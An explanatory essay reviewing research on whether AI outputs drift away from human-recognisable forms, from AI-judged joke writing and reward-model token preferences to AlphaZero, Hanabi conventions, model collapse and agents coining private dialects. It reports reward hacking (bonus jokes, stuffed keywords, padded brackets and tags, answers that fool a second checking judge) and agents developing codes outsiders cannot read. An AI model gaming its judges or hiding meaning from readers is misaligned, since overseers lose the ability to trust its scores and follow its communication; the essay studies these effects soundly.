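When the author asked GPT-4.1 to rate only how funny each joke was, Qwen kept repeating old ones. The author then added originality to the marking scheme, and Qwen began writing absurd little stories. It also started adding "bonus jokes" at the end, because GPT-4.1 gave them high marks. One joke with an added "tiny alien spaceship" got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, which the author thought were too high. A later marking scheme concentrated on humour, and one of the two top-scoring jokes involved a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1 seemed to give very high humour scores to jokes about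 the devil swindling people.

GPT-4.1 apparently rewarded an added joke whether or not it was any good. This preference is strange, since few people would find a weak joke funnier because another weak joke followed it. It does resemble a habit of stand-up comedians, who often add a second punchline to a joke that has gone down well. The text itself is ordinary English, and any reader could tell that it was meant to be funny.

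This is weak evidence about human taste, because it rests on the sense of humour of the author and a few commenters. The judge's ratings also depend on the prompt. One commenter found that Claude gave a joke 6 out of 10, but only 3 when told to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest. Another tried a similar prompt and still got a 7.

In one case from the comments, the language did break down. The aim this time was to write the least funny joke possible, and the model phi-4-reasoning produced a question about a coffee bean followed by a meaningless syllable repeated dozens of times. OpenAI's o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The joke diverged in form, but we can still tell what it was for, because writing nonsense is a fairly reasonable way to be unfunny.

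### What reward models like best

These experiments show where training ended up, but researchers can also examine a judge's taste directly. For *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Some models had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and computer code.

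The highest-scoring words were mostly uplifting. One model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", along with "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The first model's lowest scores went to slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the second's went mainly to fragments of programming code.

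To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The choices came from about 12,500 users and covered some 7,500 items. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The average was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model agreed with the human ranking on about 64% of pairs and with another model on about 78%, on average.

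The models seem to share some tastes that the website's users don't. The users put "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average. Five of the ten models chose "Unconditional love", but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context.

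A more serious difference is that "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the models'. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learn to mark down the names of minority groups because those names appear so often in the offensive examples that raters reject. A chatbot trained with such a judge could learn to avoid mentioning whole groups of people. The result is harmful, but it probably began with raters' ordinary human preference against abuse.

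Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score from one of the smaller models. The search didn't require grammar or keep the text close to ordinary writing. One of the best answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The lowest-scoring answers consisted of code. Many of the models also tended to score common words more highly, even after allowing for how positive the words were, though this varied with the question. At least for these judges, text that looks alien tends to score badly. The search couldn't try every possible answer, so stranger ones might score higher still.

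### Training without human labels

In several studies from 2026, AI systems provide both the reward and the check on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b supplied the preference labels. Models trained with ordinary AI judges followed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold-standard judge's scores began to fall. Models trained with judges that reason before giving a score learnt to write answers that deceived other AI judges as well.

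That matters because a second judge is the usual safeguard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, detects trouble by watching for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, and acknowledges that the stronger judge's scores aren't ground truth either. If the same trick fools both judges, their scores will rise together and no gap will appear.

AI judges often work from a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained with such a judge on medical questions with the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, judges of the same kind preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The training judge had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was incomplete. This divergence in method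 is familiar from students who put every phrase from the marking scheme into an essay.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote another model's instructions to improve its scores from an AI judge. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the system made the model begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the clearest change in form. A judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, which could see the correct answers, marked a model as it trained on school maths problems. The marks rose sharply, but the model's real accuracy stopped improving quite early. The model had begun adding large numbers of brackets and HTML tags, the codes that format web pages. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Gao and colleagues had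 found a KL penalty no more useful than stopping training early, though they warned that their result might depend on the settings.

The brackets worked because of a flaw in a small judge, not because of any human taste, and a better judge might not have the flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show how directly a judge's flaws can lead to reward hacking. They planted known biases in an AI judge and could then reliably reproduce the problem.

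### Alien taste or exaggerated human taste?

Most of these failures look like human taste taken too far, with the brackets as the main exception. People like summaries that state the problem, jokes with a surprise in them, medical answers that cover the main points and kind words about love. The judges learnt to reward signs of these qualities, and the models learnt to produce the signs alone. None of the experiments found a model whose aim people couldn't work out. In every case, the model was producing whatever earned high marks.

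An AI judge also doesn't remove human influence completely. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b learnt from human writing before they judged anything, so their preferences come partly from people. But there is no longer a person to say that the bonus joke wasn't funny. If each new judge learnt from the one before it and nobody collected fresh human labels, small exaggerations could build up over many generations into something much harder to recognise. Gao and colleagues' correction for fresh labels, β·d·log k, is zero when developers collect labels only once.

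## What systems do when human examples are removed

Every language model described so far, including the AI judges, was first trained on human text. Board games allow a cleaner test. The rules alone determine who wins, so researchers can train one network on human games and a similar one without any, then compare them.

### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself. Its developers gave it the rules, a scoring method and some facts about the board's shape and symmetry, but no human moves, and it started by playing at random. For each position, its neural network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the one the network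 rated highest. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online server. They then gave both networks positions from professional games and checked how often each network's top-ranked move was the one the professional had played. The human-trained network matched the professional 54.3% of the time, and AlphaGo Zero's matched 49.0%. Picking at random among a couple of hundred empty points would match less than 1% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network, trained without human games, therefore matched professionals about nine-tenths as often as the one trained to imitate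 people, though a network trained on professional games would presumably have matched them more often than one trained on amateur games.

AlphaGo Zero was also much stronger than the human-trained player, and beat it within 24 hours of starting training. A larger version, trained for 40 days, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0. This larger version agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one, at 51.3%, which suggests that getting stronger doesn't mean moving steadily away from human play, although its size and training time had both changed. It's less clear which kind of network better predicted the winners of professional games, because the paper's text describes the human-trained network as better but its table lists lower errors for AlphaGo Zero.

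Go players study joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in the corners. AlphaGo Zero discovered at least five common ones on its own. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, but it later favoured a previously unknown variation. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes the delay to the program's inability to extrapolate, which left it trying new moves semi-randomly. In the same article, David Silver says the program seemed to play in a distinctly non-human style.

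This is a real but limited divergence in method. Silver and colleagues could describe the program's games at each stage in ordinary Go terms. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, as a human beginner does, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence and territory.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Similar moves could still come from very different internal processes. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines the inside of AlphaZero's chess network, which had also learnt entirely by self-play.

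The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas for predicting some human measure of a position, such as how safe the king is, from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. To check that the network's numbers added something, they compared each probe with one given only the raw position of the pieces.

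Many human concepts became predictable as training went on. One probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives to a position. The researchers also tried to use piece counts alone to reproduce AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. During training, the weight they needed for each piece moved towards its conventional value, such as about five pawns for a rook, although nobody had given AlphaZero any piece values.

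Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, looked at games between earlier and later versions of the program. He found it easy to describe what each later version did better. The program first got much better at judging the value of pieces, then at judging when a king was in danger. Kramnik wrote his account before seeing the other results, and it fits them fairly well.

The paper discusses the limits of probes at length. A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. It can find only concepts that someone thought to look for, and these probes were applied only to positions that people had reached. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict. A few of the failures had an understandable cause. In all 12 of the most extreme cases where a probe rated White's position above Stockfish's score, White could capture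 Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will deal with it, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes the exchange into account.

AlphaZero also developed its opening theory differently from humans. Most of the earliest recorded games begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, and players gradually tried more alternatives over five centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves equal weight and then narrowed them down. It still came to favour moves that strong human players favour.

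### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The probes did not show whether AlphaZero had also learnt things that no person knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such knowledge without starting from a list of human concepts. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that accompanied particular plans in its search. They discarded any pattern that a second AI system couldn't learn to use from examples, and any that human games captured as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

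They then turned what was left into puzzles in which the player had to find AlphaZero's move. Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words.

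| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but these percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. Together they solved 13 out of 52 before and 24 after, and the fourth player solved just one more than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

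The players' comments are perhaps more convincing than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached in one move. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of the opponent's king. In one continuation, that weakness makes it worth giving up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle had played the bishop straight to the second square. After studying the calculations, they called the detour "clever" and correctly explained what it provoked. They had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and solved two of four afterwards.

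Players did not learn another concept, which involved accepting fewer pieces in return for more space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the corresponding move after it. Schut and colleagues suspect that players are too used to bringing the king to safety first. Some players wrote AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

Even the strongest players alive can therefore find an idea unfamiliar and still learn it from a handful of examples. Such an idea is recognisable in the sense used here, even if almost nobody recognises it at first. However, the search was biased towards ideas of this kind because it discarded whatever a second AI couldn't learn. We therefore can't tell from it how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge a human student would be unable to learn.

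### When a partner has to make the same choice

Go and chess are unusually well suited to self-play because they are two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, every best strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one a program learns.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Black has two popular replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, and they are about equally good. Two of the runs settled on one reply, giving it a probability of more than 85%, and the remaining two settled on the second, at around 90%.

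In a cooperative game, such an arbitrary choice can make the players fail. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor and each must step to their own left or right. They score 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide.

| | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Step left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Step right** | 0 | 1 |

If the partner steps left with probability p, stepping left scores p on average and stepping right scores 1 − p, so left is better whenever p is above one half. In self-play the partner is a copy, so a slight accidental lean to the left makes left score higher, which strengthens the lean until both copies always step left. An accidental lean to the right grows the same way. Every training run ends with a perfect score, but about half end on each side, so two agents from separate runs have about a one in two chance of colliding. If a task involves ten such choices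 that must all match, two separately trained agents have about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a card game in which players win or lose as a team. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that the team plays cards to complete five coloured stacks, for a maximum score of 25, and that each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players therefore rely on one another's hints. Agents trained by self-play score extremely well, partly by using hints as a code. An agent might say "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", whatever colour that card is.

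Agents trained together can develop conventions that a new partner won't know. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) measures the resulting drop in performance through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, and treats this as an easy way to estimate how well an agent might work with people. It reports that as the networks became more complicated, different strategies emerged and cross-play scores dropped. That fits the claim about alien outputs rather well, because the more complex systems developed more habits that outside partners didn't share.

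The paper's remedy, Other-Play, uses the game's symmetries by randomly relabelling interchangeable features, such as the colours, for one partner during training. A code based on the word "blue" then stops working, because the partner may have learnt the same colour as "red". Ranks aren't interchangeable, since a 1 has to be played before a 2. This is presumably why an Other-Play agent in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) nearly always hints at a card's rank when it wants its partner to play that card.

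*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further and trains agents to use only what a hint literally reveals, as if the partner had no conventions. The paper compares the two methods in the three-player game. Clone Bot, in the last column, is an agent trained to imitate human players.

| Training method | With copies of itself | With separately trained agents | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
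| Off-belief learning (first level) | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

An agent that gives up conventions scores about three and a half points lower with copies of itself, but it scores almost as well with strangers as with copies. Its score with the human-like partner hardly improves and is still barely half the maximum. People who play Hanabi have their own conventions, and an agent can't work those out from the rules of the game, even if it carefully avoids inventing others.

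Humans can understand all of these codes. Anyone could learn that "blue" means "leftmost card" by watching a few games or asking someone who had, and every hint is meant to help the team win. But a person who joins the team without learning the code first will misread the hints and lose.

Language models seem to have less trouble with unfamiliar partners than traditional RL agents, which do much worse at Hanabi with strangers than with copies of themselves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points at the game, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Both models learnt from human text, so they may have picked up the same ways of giving and reading hints. But they also score much lower than the trained agents, so they may simply use few signalling conventions that a partner could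 misunderstand.

### Diplomacy and the pull of human play

The board game Diplomacy shows the same contrast within a single game. Seven players control the great powers of Europe and write their orders in secret. An army usually needs another's support to advance, so players have to work out who will help them. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

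*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a self-play agent trained without human data. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the full seven-player game, it played poorly with any agent other than itself, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). The board and training method were much the same, so the difference is probably that the full game depends on conventions.

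*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* also describes agents that began with a network trained on human play and then improved by self-play. Starting from human games helped only partly, because further training tended to move the agents away from strategies that worked with human-like partners. Self-play doesn't prevent this, because when an agent changes a habit, all its partners change it too. The agents did better with human-like partners if the researchers stopped training early, or if they kept the part of the network that proposes moves as it was after learning from people.

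A more general fix is to use the KL penalty that developers apply to language models, with a model of human play as the reference. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* reports that agents with this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitators and played substantially better. Its own training method builds on the same idea.

The corridor example shows how an agent can be human-like and still better than an imitator at passing people. If 90% of people step left, an agent that copies them exactly steps left 90% of the time and passes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the people it meets. With a reward for passing and a KL penalty of strength 0.5, the earlier formula multiplies the human odds of 9 to 1 by exp((0.9 − 0.1)/0.5), or about 5. The agent then steps left at odds of about 45 to 1 and passes 88% of people. An agent trained only with copies of itself passes 90% if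 it happened to settle on left, and 10% if it settled on right.

Human examples serve two purposes. In Go, they gave a program a head start that it turned out not to need. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, they also show what other players expect, which a program cannot learn by practising with copies of itself. The same is true of ordinary language, which is also a convention.

### Language models that write their own exercises

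Some language models now train without human-written questions, and the names of the methods can suggest that they involve no people at all. In the best-known example, *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model invents programming exercises and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the results.

The exercises come in three kinds. With a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the model might have to predict the output for the input 5, which is 13. It might instead have to find an input that produces 13, or write the program after seeing that 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 7. Before an exercise enters the collection, the system runs the program to confirm that it works, is safe and gives the same result each time. The model sees earlier exercises as examples when it writes new ones.

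The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the exercises. The system starts with a pretrained model that has already learnt to program from code people wrote. People also invented the programming language and the three kinds of exercise. The researchers removed human demonstrations, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but not pretraining.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar method to answering questions with a search engine. One copy of a pretrained model writes questions and another copy answers them. As the answering model improves, easy questions bring the question-writer less reward, so it has to write harder ones that need more steps. The training uses no questions or answers written by people, but the answering model still relies on human writing for its facts, because people wrote most of the documents a search engine finds.

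Later versions move into areas where no program can check the answer. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the model that sets challenges and the model that solves them. This brings back the weakness of learned judges. A person who writes, sits and marks their own exam may never discover a mistake in their understanding, and a model in all three roles could have the same problem.

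All of these systems have learned from human examples, so they are a poor guide to what a language model would write without them. They do test whether a model can keep improving once people stop giving it tasks. The questions in Dr. Zero get harder, which is meant to keep giving the model something to learn, but a model can also run out of useful questions or start rewarding itself for bad ones. Experiments in which models learn only from their own text suggest what happens if no outside check catches these problems.

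### Training a model on its own text

The danger here is model collapse. A model trained on human text generates new text, a second model learns only from that text, a third learns only from the second's output, and so on. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among those who warned of it, attributes the collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

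Rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one human sentence in 10,000 mentions a particular village festival, and the first model has learnt this frequency perfectly. If it generates 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the festival, and a second model trained only on those sentences can't learn about it. If a mention or two survives the first round, chance can still eliminate it in the next. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the festival has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Common subjects are much less likely to disappear, so the text gradually becomes less varied.

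Errors in common features of language also build up. Suppose each model learns the average length of a sentence from 100 examples, and sentence lengths have a standard deviation of 10 words. The first model's estimate is typically off by about one word (10/√100). The second model inherits this error and adds another of about the same size in a random direction. After 100 generations the typical error is about 10 words, because independent errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number. The errors are never corrected because only the first model sees human sentences.

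The standard reply is that developers can keep the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse does not occur if they add each generation's text to the existing data instead of replacing it. In the sentence example, the new batch in generation t makes up only 1/t of the data, so its random error moves the average by only 1/t as much. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 however many generations there are. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 1.3 words instead of 10.

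Once the training data has grown to 100 times its original size, human sentences make up only 1% of it. They still keep the average from drifting, but a developer who couldn't afford to train on all the data would lose some of the benefit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites research showing that adding some new human text in every generation also works.

Collapse moves a model's text away from human writing by degrading it, so it gives little support to the claim that outputs become alien without people. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lists four related problems that researchers have described: errors that grow without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artefacts from earlier models that grow stronger. A collapsed model might repeat itself or produce noise, and people might well find the result unreadable, but it would have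 no hidden meaning, and the model would be worse at its work. Amplified artefacts come closest to something new, but they spread because later models copy them, whether or not they're useful, like the odd abbreviation that survives a filter for correct answers.

AlphaGo Zero also learnt only from its own output, but it improved for 40 days because the rules of Go determined who won each game. The results gave the network information it didn't already have in each round of training. Absolute Zero gets this kind of information by running code. Models trained on stories written by earlier models have no such source, so they can only repeat the earlier models' mistakes and add their own, unless someone keeps the human stories in the training data or judges the new ones.

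## What AI systems write when only other AI systems read it

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained AI agents to negotiate in written English over books, hats and balls. The agents first learnt from conversations between people, but when two of them went on learning from each other, their writing began to diverge from normal English. Newspapers exaggerated this into the invention of a secret machine language, but it is still one of the clearest cases of AI systems moving away from human language once they no longer had human partners.

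Each negotiation involved five to seven items. An agent could see its own point values for the items, which always added up to 10 across the whole pile, but not its partner's. If two balls were worth 4 points each to an agent and a book was worth 2, a deal that gave it both balls but not the book scored 8. After exchanging messages, each agent reported the agreed deal, and if the reports differed, both scored zero.

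The researchers first trained the agents to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. These agents wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, with the points as the reward. The agents got no points for good grammar, and clear messages helped only if the partner needed them to be clear. When both agents were learning, each could adapt to the other's habits. If one happened to repeat a word when it wanted more of something, the other could learn to respond to the repetition, much as Hanabi agents learn private hints in self-play.

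Lewis and colleagues prevented the drift by training only one of the two agents. The other stayed fixed and imitated people, so a message worked only if it had the right effect on a partner that responded roughly as a person would. They also gave the learning agent one update from the human dialogues after every four from negotiating.

The researchers measured the remaining drift using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each word. A model that gave every word in a sentence a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. On messages written by people, the imitator's perplexity was 5.47 and the trained agent's was 5.86. For an average turn of 7.6 words, the trained agent therefore assigned the person's words about 60% of the probability that the imitator did. The difference is small, and some of it may reflect different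 bargaining choices rather than worse English.

| Agent | Points against the imitator | Points against people | Deals reached with the imitator | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Trained with RL | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Trained with RL, and planning ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

The trained agents had learnt to beat the partner they practised with, but they lost this advantage against people, who agreed to fewer deals. People could still read the agents' messages, and few seemed to realise that they were dealing with a machine. Sometimes an agent feigned interest in an item it didn't value and then gave it up as a "concession", a tactic familiar from human bargaining.

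Facebook changed the training of its AI agents because their messages had drifted into repetitive strings and the team wanted agents that could talk to people, according to *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language*, an unsigned blog post (SmarterArticles, 2026). The press had reported that Facebook hurriedly shut down an AI that had invented its own language, but the post says nobody shut anything down in a panic. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, spent considerable effort correcting the story.

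The earlier result that an indifferent reward leaves the odds of strange text unchanged doesn't cover this case. It assumes a KL penalty and a fixed task, but here each agent's partner was part of the task and was also changing. So the 2017 agents support the claim that outputs can leave human language without any reward for being unreadable, though they also show that this was easy to stop.

### Models left to talk to each other

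When AI systems talk to each other today, their weights usually stay fixed, so only the growing transcript changes what they write next. The conversation can still drift, because each model responds to what the other has just written.

In May 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of Claude and let them talk with very little instruction. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with effusive thanks, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. In tests where the models were given specific tasks, some of them harmful, about 13%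 of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns.

A small bias, repeated often enough, could produce this. Suppose each reply is 5% more mystical than the message it answers, on some imaginary scale. The conversation is then about 4 times as mystical after 30 replies as when it began, and about 11 times after 50. A human would normally interrupt this by changing the subject or returning to the task. Two copies of one model share the same bias, so neither is likely to correct the other.

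Image models can behave similarly. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze and colleagues (2025) had one model draw a picture from a written prompt and another describe the picture. The first model then drew that description, and the loop continued for 100 rounds. They ran 700 of these loops from a wide range of prompts and found that the pictures settled into what they call "visual elevator music", just 12 main motifs that included stormy lighthouses, palatial interiors and cities at night.

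Lost detail probably explains much of this. If each caption has a 90% chance of mentioning an unusual detail, such as a goat on a staircase, the detail has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 captions. When a caption omits a detail, the image model fills the space with something else, and its training pictures make some choices much more likely than others. A lighthouse survives because the captioner reliably mentions it and the image model can draw one well.

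These end states are clichés. The lighthouses resemble generic hotel art, and the mutual gratitude and cosmic unity are familiar themes at some spiritual retreats. Even the blank messages are fairly easy to interpret, since people also treat silence as a fitting end to a spiritual conversation.

But the loops removed only the human reader. The models had already learnt from human words and pictures, and Anthropic had trained Claude to be warm and thoughtful. If a loop mainly exaggerates the biases its models already have, where it ends depends on those biases. If a model had picked up a habit like o3's "illusions" during training, its outputs might become much harder to recognise. Conversations without a purpose also give models no reason to develop a useful code.

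### Agreeing on new words

Models have more reason to coordinate in a naming game, where paired players each choose a name for something and score if the names match. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, reports that groups of language models settled on shared names through repeated pairings, and that a small committed minority could get a whole group to switch to a different name. The researchers found similar behaviour in four models, three from the Llama family and one version of Claude.

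The models may not have created these conventions themselves. Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, argue that models recognise the structure of the game and reproduce conventions from their pretraining data. For example, two strangers who each had to pick the same letter of the alphabet might well choose A without discussing it, and a model that had read about such games might do the same. If Barrie and Tornberg are right, the models coordinate by drawing on what people have already written, which is almost the opposite of alien communication.

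Even a newly invented word can have an ordinary meaning. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) describes five agents that had to name five unfamiliar-looking objects over 200 rounds of a game. At first they coined many different words and agreed on none, but gradually some words took over and others disappeared. The researchers could connect the surviving words to coherent English descriptions of what the objects looked like. A person wouldn't understand one of these words on its own, but could learn it by seeing it together with the object, as children learn most nouns.

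*GlossoGen* (2026) provides much better support for the claim about alien outputs. Its agents had to complete a task over several rounds, with a time budget of either 150 or 2,000 seconds. In some versions, they could discuss how things had gone in a "postmortem" between rounds. Their messages moved away from English when they had only 150 seconds and could hold postmortems. With 2,000 seconds, their messages stayed closer to English because, according to the paper, they had no need to depart from it.

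The postmortem matters because agents have to agree on a code before it is useful. If one agent decides that "k7" means "the left valve has jammed, so send the second team", the abbreviation saves time only if its partner knows this. The negotiating agents of 2017 could agree on a code only through training, but a modern language model can propose one in plain English and start using it in the next round, without any change to its weights.

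According to *GlossoGen*, the messages went beyond abbreviations and showed signs of a systematic language whose meaning wasn't apparent from its form. Examples came from three models. Unlike the odd reasoning in most experiments on private chains of thought, some of this text was useful as well as hard to read. The agents still failed in most of the runs with the short time limit.

The researchers measured distance from English using perplexity under GPT-2, an English language model from 2019. Perplexity here measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the agents' messages, whereas Lewis and colleagues measured how poorly their agents predicted human messages. GPT-2 would also predict a part number or a chemical formula poorly, so a high score doesn't establish that a message is in code. The example messages are therefore also important evidence.

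*GlossoGen* argues that most people would struggle to decode the successful messages "without significant time and context". The messages are therefore near the boundary of human-recognisable output, since the definition allows the reader time and ordinary tools. A reader could probably learn much of the code from a record of the postmortems, where the agents discussed it, but could not do so from a single intercepted message.

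### Eight simulated worlds and a strange dialect

On 15 September 2026, the Guardian reported that agents living together in simulated worlds had developed dialects that outsiders found hard to follow. Emergence, a New York AI company, ran the experiment. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the agents' messages had become unintelligible to humans, but the study supports a more modest conclusion.

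The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, an article in Russian, draws on Emergence's full report. Eight virtual worlds each began with ten agents. In seven worlds, all the agents ran on models from a single developer, and the eighth combined models from several. Most of the worlds ran for 16 days. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted on joint decisions, but nobody asked them to develop a language.

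The study classed 40% of messages as incomprehensible in the world that used Google's Gemini, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Other language models made these judgements, following instructions to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. The Insider stresses that these estimates are not a count of messages that human researchers tried and failed to decipher.

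SmarterArticles gives higher figures, including roughly 55% for Gemini and 50% for OpenAI, and attributes them to human reviewers. It describes them as levels "reached" in the first days, so part of the gap could come from comparing a peak with an average. The Insider is the better source on who did the judging, because it describes the report's method.

An automated judge's errors can greatly distort such numbers. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of the messages that a trained observer couldn't follow, but also flags 20% of those the observer could. If it flags 40% of all messages, the true share is about 29%, because 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.71 comes to about 0.40. If it flags 30%, the true share is only about 14%. These error rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody can tell how many of the flagged messages a human reader could have followed.

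The most quoted sentence came from a Claude agent, which described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The sentence is hard to understand without knowing that the agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". The paper had apparently been through three reviews and become more accurate after each. SmarterArticles adds that agents in the mixed world used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the result. Editors already ask colleagues for a cold read of a draft, so the agents had extended an existing English expression.

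In the world where agents used models from the French company Mistral, they kept repeating a phrase about the ledger remembering. It meant that a shared record preserved what each agent had done and that others would take it into account. The phrase appeared about 5,000 times, or about 30 times per agent per day if all ten agents were active for 16 days, which makes it closer to a slogan than a message. SmarterArticles reports that the Mistral agents' messages remained broadly legible, so a group can constantly repeat a phrase of its own and still be easy to follow.

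The setting helps to explain both phrases. The agents had an economy and reputation scores, so they had good reason to talk about trust, records and independent checks. They also had lasting memories. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which describes the platform and an earlier run, says that each agent kept a record of events, a diary summarising its experiences, and notes on its relationships. An agent that wrote "cold hands" in its diary could reread the phrase later and use it again in conversation. A phrase could become established this way over days, without any training.

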